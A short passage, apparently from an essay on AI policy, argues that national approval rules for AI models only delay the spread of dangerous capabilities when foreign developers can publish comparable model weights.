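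A country that wants to protect its own customers can apply the same rules to imports, so foreign competitors matter less. The FDA does this with foreign drugs, and the EU does it with American models. But a national approval requirement can't stop a dangerous capability from spreading worldwide. If a foreign developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, people can download it even if an American regulator has refused to approve the domestic one. The refusal would then only delay the spread. If foreign developers were six months behind, software companies would have about six months to repair their products before a new hacking ability became public.
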